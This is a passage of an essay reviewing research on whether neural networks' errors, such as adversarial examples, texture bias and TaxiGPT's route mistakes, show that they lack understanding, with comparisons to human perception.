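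Firestone proposed treating machines the same way. Researchers can give a machine human limitations, give people a machine's limitations, or choose different materials for each so that the task suits both. The first proposal matters for adversarial examples because a network receives the exact numbers in an image file, while people see the image through a screen and their eyes. Some perturbations are too small to change any value on an ordinary 8-bit display, so a person looking at that display sees the original picture and has not passed the test that the network failed. The second matters for fooling images because a classifier must choose one of its labels and cannot answer "static".

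Experiments with cropped photographs illustrate the third proposal. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch that shows the cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy collapses if the patch shrinks slightly. Networks' accuracy on the same patches declined gradually, and the researchers concluded that human and machine recognition differ fundamentally. But they had selected the patches for people. When Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) selected patches for the networks instead, in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, the networks' accuracy collapsed just as suddenly.

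Firestone also described a failure that he thought would survive such checks. Researchers trained nine image networks on simple drawings and asked whether two shapes were the same or different. People find this trivial, but all nine networks performed at or near chance. The networks and people chose between the same two answers, and low visual acuity could not explain the gap. The researchers took this as a fundamental inability of feedforward networks, which pass information in one direction only. But Funke and colleagues later found that networks might not need feedback for visual reasoning tasks. A careful test can show that particular networks have not learned something, but much more evidence is needed to show that no network of that type could learn it.

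Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, extended the distinction to language models. They define competence without any mention of knowledge, as the computational capacity to meet the standard of success on a task under ideal conditions. They list three kinds of obstacle that can hide it:

- The test may demand an extra skill. A model asked which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is better English often does worse than the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences would suggest.
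- The model may have too little room to compute. Some models fail a problem when they must answer at once and solve it after writing out intermediate steps.
- Another process may interfere. Small networks trained on a type of addition had already formed a general method, but answers they had memorised earlier continued to spoil their results until further training removed them.

Grzankowski and colleagues also cite language models' well-known difficulty in counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Software splits text into chunks called tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model receives a code for each chunk instead of the individual letters. The mistake is therefore more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning, and is little evidence of whether the model can count or reason in general.

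An appeal to "ideal conditions" could excuse any mistake, but Millière and Rathkopf offer a test that limits it. An obstacle is separate from the competence if the parts of the system that cause the failure do not contribute to its ordinary successes. The splitting of "strawberry" passes this test because it happens before the model processes the word. The panda error does not pass so easily. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated the perturbation from the network's own gradient, so it acted through the same weights that produce correct labels for ordinary photographs. A defender of the network needs a different reply, for instance that those weights respond to real patterns that people cannot see.

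It can also be unclear which features are part of a capacity, which Grzankowski and colleagues call the specificity problem. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but a creature could probably have beliefs without this discomfort. Similarly, ignoring invisible changes to pixels might be part of having the concept of a panda, or it might only be a feature of human eyes. Critics who treat the panda error as evidence that a network lacks the concept assume that ignoring such changes is part of having it.

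People make systematic errors too. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Nobody infers that they cannot understand questions. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other creatures against an exaggerated view of human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies this to deep learning, and argues that critics have examined the machines' scores carefully but have barely examined the supposed human equivalent. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) proposes two ways to be consistent: discounting some of the models' errors as we do our own, or counting human errors under matched conditions. Jia and Liang did the second when they tested people on the same altered paragraphs as the reading programs.

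### Errors and the scale of intelligence

Critics have also used adversarial examples as evidence about intelligence as a whole. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, suspect that critics who dismiss classifiers because of these examples often assume that every creature and machine can be placed on a single scale of intelligence. If that were so, they argue, one mistake that no human would make, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, would be enough to place a system far below us.

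Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weigh them against one another. People cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and a machine with a very different design should have different gaps. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this "strange intelligence". On their view, a bizarre error reveals a blind spot and, by itself, little else. Human optical illusions are blind spots too, and we do not treat them as evidence that people lack general intelligence. The same reasoning limits what enthusiasts can infer from a machine's high IQ test score.

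A mistake that a toddler would not make is weak evidence that a system is less intelligent than a toddler, even if intelligence is a single scale. Chess ratings put players on one scale, and strong players still blunder. A single error would place a system below us only if nobody at our level ever made errors of that kind.

Goodfellow et al. and Marcus, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote as examples, were writing more narrowly about whether networks have learned particular concepts. A system could excel at many other tasks and still lack the concept of a panda, so the claim that intelligence has many dimensions does not settle that question. More relevantly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest that a fooled classifier responds reasonably, though by an alien process, to features that people cannot see. If so, the network has a different concept from ours, which critics could call the wrong one.

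### A good map inside a poor navigator

According to all these objections, a capacity might be present despite a failure. Finding out whether it is requires looking inside the system. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) draws on many studies that have done this with language models. It describes a model as a collection of mechanisms of uneven quality that work in parallel, like a jury that must return one verdict although some members are experts and others are guessing.

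A wrong answer does not show whether a network has a mechanism that could have produced the right one. The mechanism may be missing, but it may also be inactive, active but applied to the wrong case, outweighed by less reliable mechanisms, or short of computing time. In one study of models that had to balance brackets, researchers raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100% by amplifying reliable mechanisms that worse ones had outweighed.

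Queloz and Beckmann's main example of a mechanism applied to the wrong case is a model they call TaxiGPT. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained it on routes through Manhattan for *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns such as north or north-west, and the model learned to predict the next turn. The best-performing version was trained on random walks through the streets, and nearly all the turns it predicted were legal.

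To find the map these predictions implied, Vafa and colleagues had the model produce routes for 6,400 pairs of start and destination, then drew the streets that the routes would require. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. To check whether a model with a correct map could have produced this through occasional errors, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan. They also forced the model to take detours by replacing three quarters of its turns with the legal turn it rated lowest, and the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 51%. They concluded that their models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

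In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) averaged the random-walk model's internal state over many visits to each intersection, then subtracted the average for all intersections. This gave each intersection a characteristic pattern. On new rides, they matched the model's internal state to the closest pattern and could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of the intersections.

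Researchers also edited the pattern, because a pattern they can read might still play no part in the model's predictions. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the destination but in different directions. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's pattern from the model's internal state and added the other's. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the correct turn for the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in only 8% of trials when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections. These results show that the model had a good map and used it to choose turns.

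The model made these errors because it lost track of its place on the map. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its internal state, so their patterns overlap. Training rides started about 9 moves from the destination, but the pairs that Vafa and colleagues had sampled for their map were typically 32 moves apart. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the signal for the true position weakened and noise grew. The pattern for a wrong intersection could then become the most active, and the model chose a turn that was legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual position. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In their version of the detour test, success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The repair removed about two thirds of the failures in the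 first test but only about a quarter in the second, so it leaves many of the detour failures unexplained.

Vafa and colleagues had also trained models on shortest routes, with and without some variation to imitate traffic. In the table below, the figures for readable intersections come from Beckmann and colleagues, and those for valid rides come from Vafa and colleagues.

| Training routes | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy | Valid rides, no detours | Valid rides, 10% of turns forced | Valid rides, 75% of turns forced |
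|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, with variation | 17.1% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 99% | 100% | 51% |

Without detours the three models look alike, but forcing one turn in ten separates the model with a good map from the other two almost completely. For those two, it was largely right to infer from failure that the map was missing. The size of the difference depends on the method. Vafa and colleagues used another technique and could read the current position from all three models more than 90% of the time. But when Beckmann and colleagues edited the positions, the edits also worked far less often in the two models trained on shortest routes. Failure was therefore a good sign of a poor map only when the detours were mild.

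Queloz and Beckmann say that a model understands what it is doing in a given case only if a sound mechanism responds to the case correctly and controls the output. They therefore separate the depth of a model's understanding, meaning how accurate and general its mechanisms are, from how much control those mechanisms have over what it does. When TaxiGPT made an illegal turn, its good internal map did not control the output, so they do not conclude that it understood Manhattan all along. The study is also about one small model in a world with a fixed list of places and moves, and it does not show that GoogLeNet had a good internal concept of a panda.

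### Which failures are good evidence

Critics can accept that one failure proves little and still have a good reply. A system without a concept, they can say, must be using something else in its place, so it will fail systematically when that something changes, even if the change is irrelevant to the concept. Queloz and Beckmann describe a network that learned to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. It did well but relied partly on the names of actors who tended to appear in good or bad reviews. When researchers swapped one name for another, the network often reversed its verdict. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, Mitchell reports that a system for identifying skin cancers in photographs was using the presence of a ruler as an important cue. A missing concept explains such failures well, and the explanation also helps researchers find more of them.

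Systematic errors do not prove that a concept is missing, because a faulty way of applying a concept can also produce them. TaxiGPT's errors were systematic, as the comparison with random slips showed, but its map was still good. Finding that a model uses a shortcut does not prove that a capacity is missing either. The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. Neither method would give the answer alone, but together they give 95.

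Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what critics need:

odds of no understanding after a failure = odds before × P(failure | no understanding) / P(failure | understanding)

The fraction compares how often systems without understanding would fail the test with how often systems that understand would. Suppose we start from even odds and consider two tests. In one, an attacker searches for an input that fools the system. In the other, someone makes an ordinary change that is irrelevant to the concept, without using the system to choose it. The failure rates below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

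| Test | Failure rate with understanding | Failure rate without understanding | Chance of no understanding after a failure | Chance of no understanding after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determined search | 90% | 99% | 52% | 9% |
| Ordinary variation | 5% | 60% | 92% | 30% |

Failing the determined search multiplies the odds that a system lacks understanding by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, which raises the probability from 50% to only 52%. Failing under ordinary variation multiplies them by 0.60/0.05, or 12, which raises the probability to 92%. Systems without understanding fail the search more often than the ordinary test, but failing the search is much weaker evidence because systems with understanding usually fail it too. Surviving the search would be impressive because so few systems do.

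As evidence of a missing capacity, one failure under ordinary variation would count as much as about 26 independent failures found by adversarial search. Thousands of photographs that fool a network are not independent failures if they all exploit the same weakness in it. Repeated ordinary failures can also share a cause. Beckmann and colleagues traced TaxiGPT's poor results on three different tests to the same trouble with its position.

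Critics may reject the figure of 90%. If a determined search would defeat only 10% of systems that understand, a defeat would raise the chance of no understanding to 91%, and the panda would be strong evidence. Much of the disagreement about adversarial examples is over how often a search would defeat a system that understands. The rate may be high because a search can try an enormous range of changes and keep the worst, so a system could ignore all but one in a million irrelevant changes and still be defeated. Small changes also add up in any system that sums thousands of inputs roughly linearly, whatever concepts it has. People, however, seem to understand pandas without being so easy to fool, which suggests a lower rate, although nobody can calculate a gradient for a human brain and attack it in the same way.

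Obstacles to performance also affect this fraction. If splitting words into tokens makes 60% of models miscount letters, both among those that can count and among those that can't, the fraction is 1 and the mistake is not evidence either way. Testers can make failure informative again by removing the obstacle, as the psychologists did when they replaced speech with signs for Nim. They should also include changes that matter to the concept, as Queloz and Beckmann recommend, because a system that ignored every change would pass a test made only of irrelevant ones.

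A failure is strong evidence that a capacity is missing when an ordinary, irrelevant change causes it, when those who have the concept rarely fail under the same conditions, and when it persists after testers have removed other obstacles. Jia and Liang's random version comes close to this standard, since people lost far fewer points on it than the models did. It is good evidence that those models did not grasp what they read. The altered Breakout games are somewhat weaker evidence, because even a player who understands walls might need time to adjust. The panda is weaker still, because its perturbation was calculated to fool the network. To learn more from it, one has to find out what the network was responding to in the altered picture.

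## Do fooled networks respond to noise or to features people cannot see?

Researchers at first tended to explain adversarial examples as accidents. They thought a perturbation exploited an oddity of high-dimensional data or a coincidence in the training set, and had nothing to do with pandas or gibbons. If so, a network that changes its answer because of the perturbation is responding to noise, and critics can add that it has learned nothing real about either animal. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* and rejected it. They argued that networks are easy to fool because they have learned patterns that really predict the labels but that people cannot see.

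### Features that help until someone attacks

Ilyas and colleagues call any function that turns an image into a number a feature. A measure of how furry an image looks would be one. Take a task with two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1, and scale each feature f so that it averages zero and has a variance of one. The feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over ordinary images x. In other words, f tends to be higher for one label than for the other. The feature is robust if this average stays above zero even when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation δ for every image:

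E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. Suppose a feature averages 0.4 on ordinary images, and an invisible perturbation can move it by 1 in either direction. An attack can lower its average to −0.6, which makes it point to the wrong label. A feature that averages 0.9 and that an attacker can move by only 0.3 still averages 0.6 under attack.

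Ordinary training does not favour features people can see, such as ears and tails, over those they cannot, because it reinforces any pattern that reduces the loss. The linear explanation concerned how tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the network's output, whereas Ilyas and colleagues asked whether those pixel changes, taken together, correspond to anything in ordinary photographs.

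### Training a network on wrong labels

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, dogs and planes. It had five steps:

1. They trained a network in the usual way on correctly labelled photographs.
2. For each training photograph, they chose a target label, say "cat" for a picture of a dog, and calculated a small perturbation that made the network answer "cat".
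3. They filed the altered photograph under "cat", although to a person it still showed a dog.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these altered photographs alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

In one version they chose the target labels at random, and in a stricter version they used a fixed rule that labeled every cat, for instance, as a deer. Under the fixed rule, the visible content of the pictures was consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned from that content would call ordinary cats deer and score close to zero. They also ran both versions on a reduced form of ImageNet.

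| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary photographs from the reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, labels shifted by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks scored far above the 10% that guessing would achieve on CIFAR-10, although their training set looked mislabelled to people. Only the perturbations connected the pictures to their new labels. If the perturbations had exploited quirks of the first network, the new networks would have learned those quirks and failed on ordinary photographs. A perturbation towards "cat" must therefore contain something that ordinary photographs of cats also contain.

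The result also suggests that one altered image fools many networks because they learn similar non-robust features from similar photographs. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the altered pictures. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures.

A companion experiment removed non-robust features from the training set. To replace each training picture, the team adjusted the pixels of an unrelated photograph until an adversarially trained network responded to it internally as it did to the original picture. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images had some resistance to attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated this and found that the resistance was limited. When each pixel could change by 3/255 of its range, the network was 42.2%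 accurate, against 3.7% for an ordinary one. At 8/255 its accuracy was only 2.0%, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

### Leaks, bugs and copied mistakes

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that everyone who tried to reproduce the experiments succeeded, including two researchers who had begun as sceptics. Both also found limits to what the experiments show.

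Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that a perturbation towards "cat" might make a picture very slightly more cat-like in ways that people could in principle see. With random labels, learning even a faint trace like this would improve accuracy. Goh trained a simple classifier on robust features alone, and it reached 23.5% accuracy from the random-label pictures, so part of the 63.3% probably comes from such traces. From the pictures with shifted labels it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% from shifted labels is therefore the better evidence for useful features that people cannot see.

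The other sceptic, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. Each perturbation had to make one network give the target label while ten other networks, trained on the same task, still gave the correct one. These examples fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas examples from a standard attack fooled a freshly trained network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on Nakkiran's examples with shifted labels learned to match those labels to the visible objects, as a person would. It gave the shifted label to 75.9% of ordinary photographs and the correct label to 2.5%.

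Nakkiran also made a task with no hidden patterns to find. Each image was all black (−1) or all white (+1) apart from slight noise, and one in ten had the wrong label. A simple classifier could label the images correctly even if an attacker changed every pixel by 0.9, but a deep network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels was fooled by changes of 0.01. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are bugs of this sort. In their original paper, they had meant only that fixing these bugs would not remove the rest.

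Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, had it label the 50,000 training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these photographs with their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. Wallace argued that the mistakes carry information about the first network, so the second partly copies it. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the second network copies useful features. A mediocre network may call a horse on grass a frog because it associates green with frogs, and a new network that learns this association will get some real frogs right. They also pointed out that the labels on Nakkiran's examples matched the first network's answers just as well, yet the second network learned nothing useful from them.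 The reply is persuasive, but people can see a green background, so success with wrong labels does not by itself prove that a feature is invisible.

Seven years later, Crawford and colleagues estimated how common the two kinds of adversarial example are. They attacked one network and checked how the perturbations affected four others that differed only in their random starting points. They classed a perturbation as exploiting a flaw specific to the attacked network if the others' reaction was under a tenth of the typical difference between ordinary images with the two labels. By this measure, about 64% of successful attacks exploited such flaws when pixels could change by up to 1/255, about the size of the panda perturbation. The share fell to 40% at 3/255 and to 0.2% at 8/255. After a slight crop, rotation or change of colour, 86% of examples built with Nakkiran's method went back to their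 original label.

The panda picture, which critics cite most often, may therefore have fooled GoogLeNet more because of a flaw in the network than because the picture contained real features of gibbons. But the figures come from a different network and much smaller photographs, so the question remains open.

### How far the hidden features carry

A feature can be real but have limited use. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five collections of medical images. On tissue slides, the network that had only non-robust features to learn from reached 59.2% accuracy, against 11% for guessing. The team then compared ordinary networks, which use every feature, with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. They tested both kinds on familiar images and on images degraded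 with blur, noise or altered contrast.

| Images | All features, familiar images | Mainly robust features, familiar images | All features, degraded images | Mainly robust features, degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Eye scans | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

The non-robust features raised accuracy by 10 to 12 points on familiar images, which noise could not have done. On degraded images, relying on them lowered accuracy by 21 to 33 points in four of the five collections, the exception being the pneumonia images. For those four, the critics are right that the skill is narrow, because the hidden patterns come partly from how the pictures were taken and stored.

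Hidden features can also mislead a network when nobody has attacked it. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary network was wrong on 2,140 of them, or 4.3%, and only the adversarially trained one was wrong on 5,002. When the team filtered out the finest detail, the ordinary network got 31.8% of the 2,140 right. Some improvement is expected, because it had got all of these photographs wrong and almost any change would correct a few. In a better test, the team moved the fine detail from these photographs onto others, where it produced the same wrong answer only 0.17% of the time. The misleading patterns seem to work only in combination with the picture they came from.

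Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) challenged Ilyas and colleagues most directly, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They argued that a truly useful feature should help a network however it learns, and they tried three training methods that do not use labels: matching two altered versions of the same picture, filling in missing patches, and removing added noise. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with the accuracy reached using ordinary pictures. In the worst case across all methods, including training with labels, CIFAR-10 pictures reduced to robust features gave 79% of that accuracy, and pictures reduced to non-robust features gave 31%. On a small version of ImageNet, the shares were 67% and 13%.

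Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. Their results are good evidence that the features are narrow, but not that they are noise, because the features still predict labels in photographs the network was not trained on.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, looked for the cause in how networks store features. A layer with 20 internal units could keep 20 features separate. It can hold many more if only a few are active at a time, but then they overlap, which researchers call superposition. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, whose combined effect resembles a feature that isn't in the picture. In small artificial networks with 100 features and 20 units, more overlap generally made the networks easier to fool, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In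 a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could show only that adversarial training reduced overlap, and only indirectly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), where the idea originated, left open how much it explains in practice.

On this account, training on perturbed pictures works because the perturbations are made of fragments of useful features. It would also mean that a fooled network may have a sound feature for pandas that interference masks, much as TaxiGPT had a good map but failed to track its position on it.

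### A cat with elephant skin

Some of the features that networks and people use differently are easy to see. Nguyen and colleagues had already inferred from fooling images that networks learn textures and parts more than overall structure. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) measured this with 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, made using software that repaints one picture in the style of another. One image showed a cat with its outline intact but with elephant skin as its surface. A standard network, ResNet-50, labelled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence.

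After being told that there was no right answer, people saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Of the responses that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's and 31.2% of those from GoogLeNet, the network that had mistaken the panda. Psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, reached a similar conclusion that year using pictures such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. The networks they tested could use short stretches of edge but not an object's overall form.

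Networks rely on texture largely because of the pictures they are trained on. Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that receives only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they fit together. It still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. When small patches are enough to score this well, a network has little need to learn shapes. The team therefore repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. The same ResNet-50 design, trained on these pictures, chose shape over texture 81% of the time. It was also more accurate under almost every distortion they tried, although it had not trained on any of them.

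Much larger models have come closer to people's preference for shape without training on repainted pictures. Google researchers reported in 2023 that ViT-22B, a vision model with 22 billion parameters, chose shape over texture in 87% of cases where the two conflicted. Texture bias therefore belongs to certain networks and their training, and critics cannot treat it as a permanent limit of deep learning.

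Elephant skin is also a real property of elephants. A network that answers "elephant" has responded to good evidence but weighed it differently than a person would. The experiment still counts against the belief, common before 2018, that these networks recognised objects by assembling their parts into shapes. That belief was an overattribution, shared by proponents and neuroscientists as well as journalists.

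### Real patterns or artefacts of processing

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that a pattern can be an artefact, a possibility that the choice between signal and noise leaves out. A lens flare in a photograph can be used to predict where the light source was and how bright it was, but the flare was not in the scene. The light and the lens produced it together. In an example from Buckner's own experience, sunlight flickering through the trees of one particular forest reliably brought on a visual migraine, a jagged shimmer across the field of vision, which predicted the forest perfectly although it was not a feature of the forest.

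Non-robust features might be artefacts of this kind, produced when a network's layers process certain pictures, or they might be real properties that human senses miss. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks plain to people. Those contrasts can decide whether a mating display succeeds. Buckner suggests that deep learning may predict protein folding so well because it detects patterns spread across the whole molecule that people cannot grasp. A feature is therefore not necessarily an artefact just because people cannot see it.

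The question resembles a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date supports "emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "emeralds are green", yet nobody predicts grue emeralds. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive. Networks do not share that history, and Buckner argues that their features may be a different starting place for science, possibly a better one in fields where evolution gave people little help.

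Buckner proposes three tests for telling artefacts from real features: finding out which design choices produce which features, checking whether quite different methods find the same ones, and seeing whether changing a feature changes anything else in the world. Existing results on the second test are mixed. Networks of different designs learn the same non-robust features, which suggests a real pattern, but Li and colleagues found that these features carry over badly to other ways of learning, which points towards an artefact. Buckner adds that the answer can depend on the purpose. A film director who wants lens flares in a scene, for example, does not regard them as artefacts.

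The meaning of "it does not understand" depends on which possibility is true. If the perturbations are noise, critics are right that the network was responding to nothing, and Nakkiran's examples show that this happens. If they are artefacts, the network identifies pandas through a side effect of its processing, and its success is a poor guide to what it will do when conditions change. If they are real properties, the network has learned something about pandas that people have not, and critics can claim only that it does not understand pandas as we do. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben argued in 2023 that networks learn both human and non-human concepts. If he is right, a fooled network may have a concept close to ours along with several alien ones, and the error shows only that an alien one produced the answer in that case.

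Critics can accept all this and still reply that prediction is not enough. A pattern may be an excellent sign of pandas without being part of what makes an animal a panda, since attackers can reverse the pattern in an image that still shows a panda. Buckner's third test supports the critics, although Buckner warns that some sciences do not require a demonstrated causal role. On the critics' view, a network that relies on such patterns has learned signs of a category but not what makes something belong to it.

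The reply is sound, but it applies to visible features too. Dyeing a panda's fur does not change its species, so the black and white patches that people go by are also only signs. But people also know that an animal can look like a panda without being one, and they stop calling it a panda when they learn that it is a dyed dog. Buckner cites the psychologists Zhou and Firestone, who suggest that image networks lack this distinction between what something looks like and what it is. A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot express the distinction, even if it judges entirely by shape and no perturbation can fool it. Critics who base their case on causes therefore have a good argument that GoogLeNet lacks the human concept of a panda, but the argument does not depend on the altered photograph.

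## Are people fooled by the same images?

Critics point out that a person, who understands what a panda is, still sees one in the altered photograph, so the network's error looks like a sign that it lacks understanding. A common reply is that being fooled does not show a lack of understanding, because people make errors of this sort too when they see optical illusions. Two lines of equal length look unequal when the arrowheads at their ends point outwards on one and inwards on the other, yet nobody concludes that people don't understand length.

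Goodfellow rejected this comparison in 2015, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*. He noted that one altered image often fools many networks. If our brains made the same kind of mistake, he argued, these images would fool us too, as optical illusions. Since they don't, he concluded that our mistakes are of another kind. He even cited people as proof that adversarial examples can be classified correctly.

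This is a good argument against the claim that people share the networks' weakness. But the brain might have a similar weakness to other images, which would be hard to find without a gradient. No one had yet thoroughly tested whether the networks' images affect people at all. Goodfellow later joined two teams that tested this.

Later tests have produced three findings that are easy to confuse. People can often guess which wrong label a machine will give. They slightly favour that label when they have to choose. In some conditions they also misread the picture, and only this finding resembles GoogLeNet's mistake with the panda.

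### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tried to make the effect carry over to people. They calculated each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, since an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They also added a processing step that blurs the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 of its 255 steps, about 32 times the size of the panda perturbation. The changes were visible, but people with time to look generally still saw the original object.

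The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering random patterns. They then pressed one of two buttons, "cat" or "dog". Other sessions used spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. With so little time, people made mistakes even on unaltered pictures, which made a small additional effect easier to detect.

A perturbation might cause errors merely by degrading the picture, so the team also showed pictures with the same perturbation added upside down. Flipping it preserves its strength but breaks its match with the picture. The flipped version changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the unflipped attacks succeeded against them 57% to 89% of the time. People did worse with the unflipped perturbation in 61 of 91 comparisons, counting each person once for each pair of categories they saw. In *Subtle adversarial image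 manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) estimate, from what appear to be the same data, that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points.

In another condition, both answers were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane that the team had perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". A perturbation that only spoiled the picture would not favour either answer, but people chose the target answer more than half the time in all three groups. The perturbations therefore carried some information about the target that people could use, which fits the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations contain real features.

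Elsayed and colleagues offered two possible explanations for why the effect depended on a brief glimpse. The brain's visual system has many feedback connections, which need time to work and may make people more robust than networks that pass information in one direction. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may be just as easy to fool, but with images that such networks can't be used to find. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

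### Guessing what a machine will answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to "think like a machine". They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess those answers. About 1,800 people took part online in eight experiments, and each picture stayed on the screen until the participant responded. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 of the patterned fooling images made by Nguyen and colleagues. For each image, they chose between the machine's label and a label taken from another image, and they picked the machine's label 74% of the time.

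Later experiments made the task harder or changed the images. In one, people chose between the machine's label and its second choice, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a golden blob. In others, people chose among all 48 labels, matched coloured static to a label, or judged altered digits, small patches in the corner of a photograph, or computer models of objects with misleading surfaces. For most of these experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of people who matched the machine more often than chance. That share was always above 80%.

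Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure makes weak agreement look strong. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses at random will match the machine about once. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. By that standard, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated how often the average person gave the machine's answer.

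| Images and task | People who matched the machine more often than chance | Average agreement with the machine | Agreement expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static, choice of eight images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
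| Altered digits, nine labels | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a patch in the corner, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with misleading surfaces, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Each of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels agreed with the machine on fewer than half of the images. Agreement was still above chance, so Dujmović and colleagues ran new experiments to find out why. They suspected that people were ruling out labels by colour or simple shapes. A network had labelled one fooling image, a glowing orange curve, as "volcano" with over 99% confidence. In the new test, the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all objects that can include such a curve. When 100 people labelled ten images with alternatives chosen this way, they matched the machine 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Another 100 people, who saw the same images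 with random alternatives, matched it 49.8% of the time.

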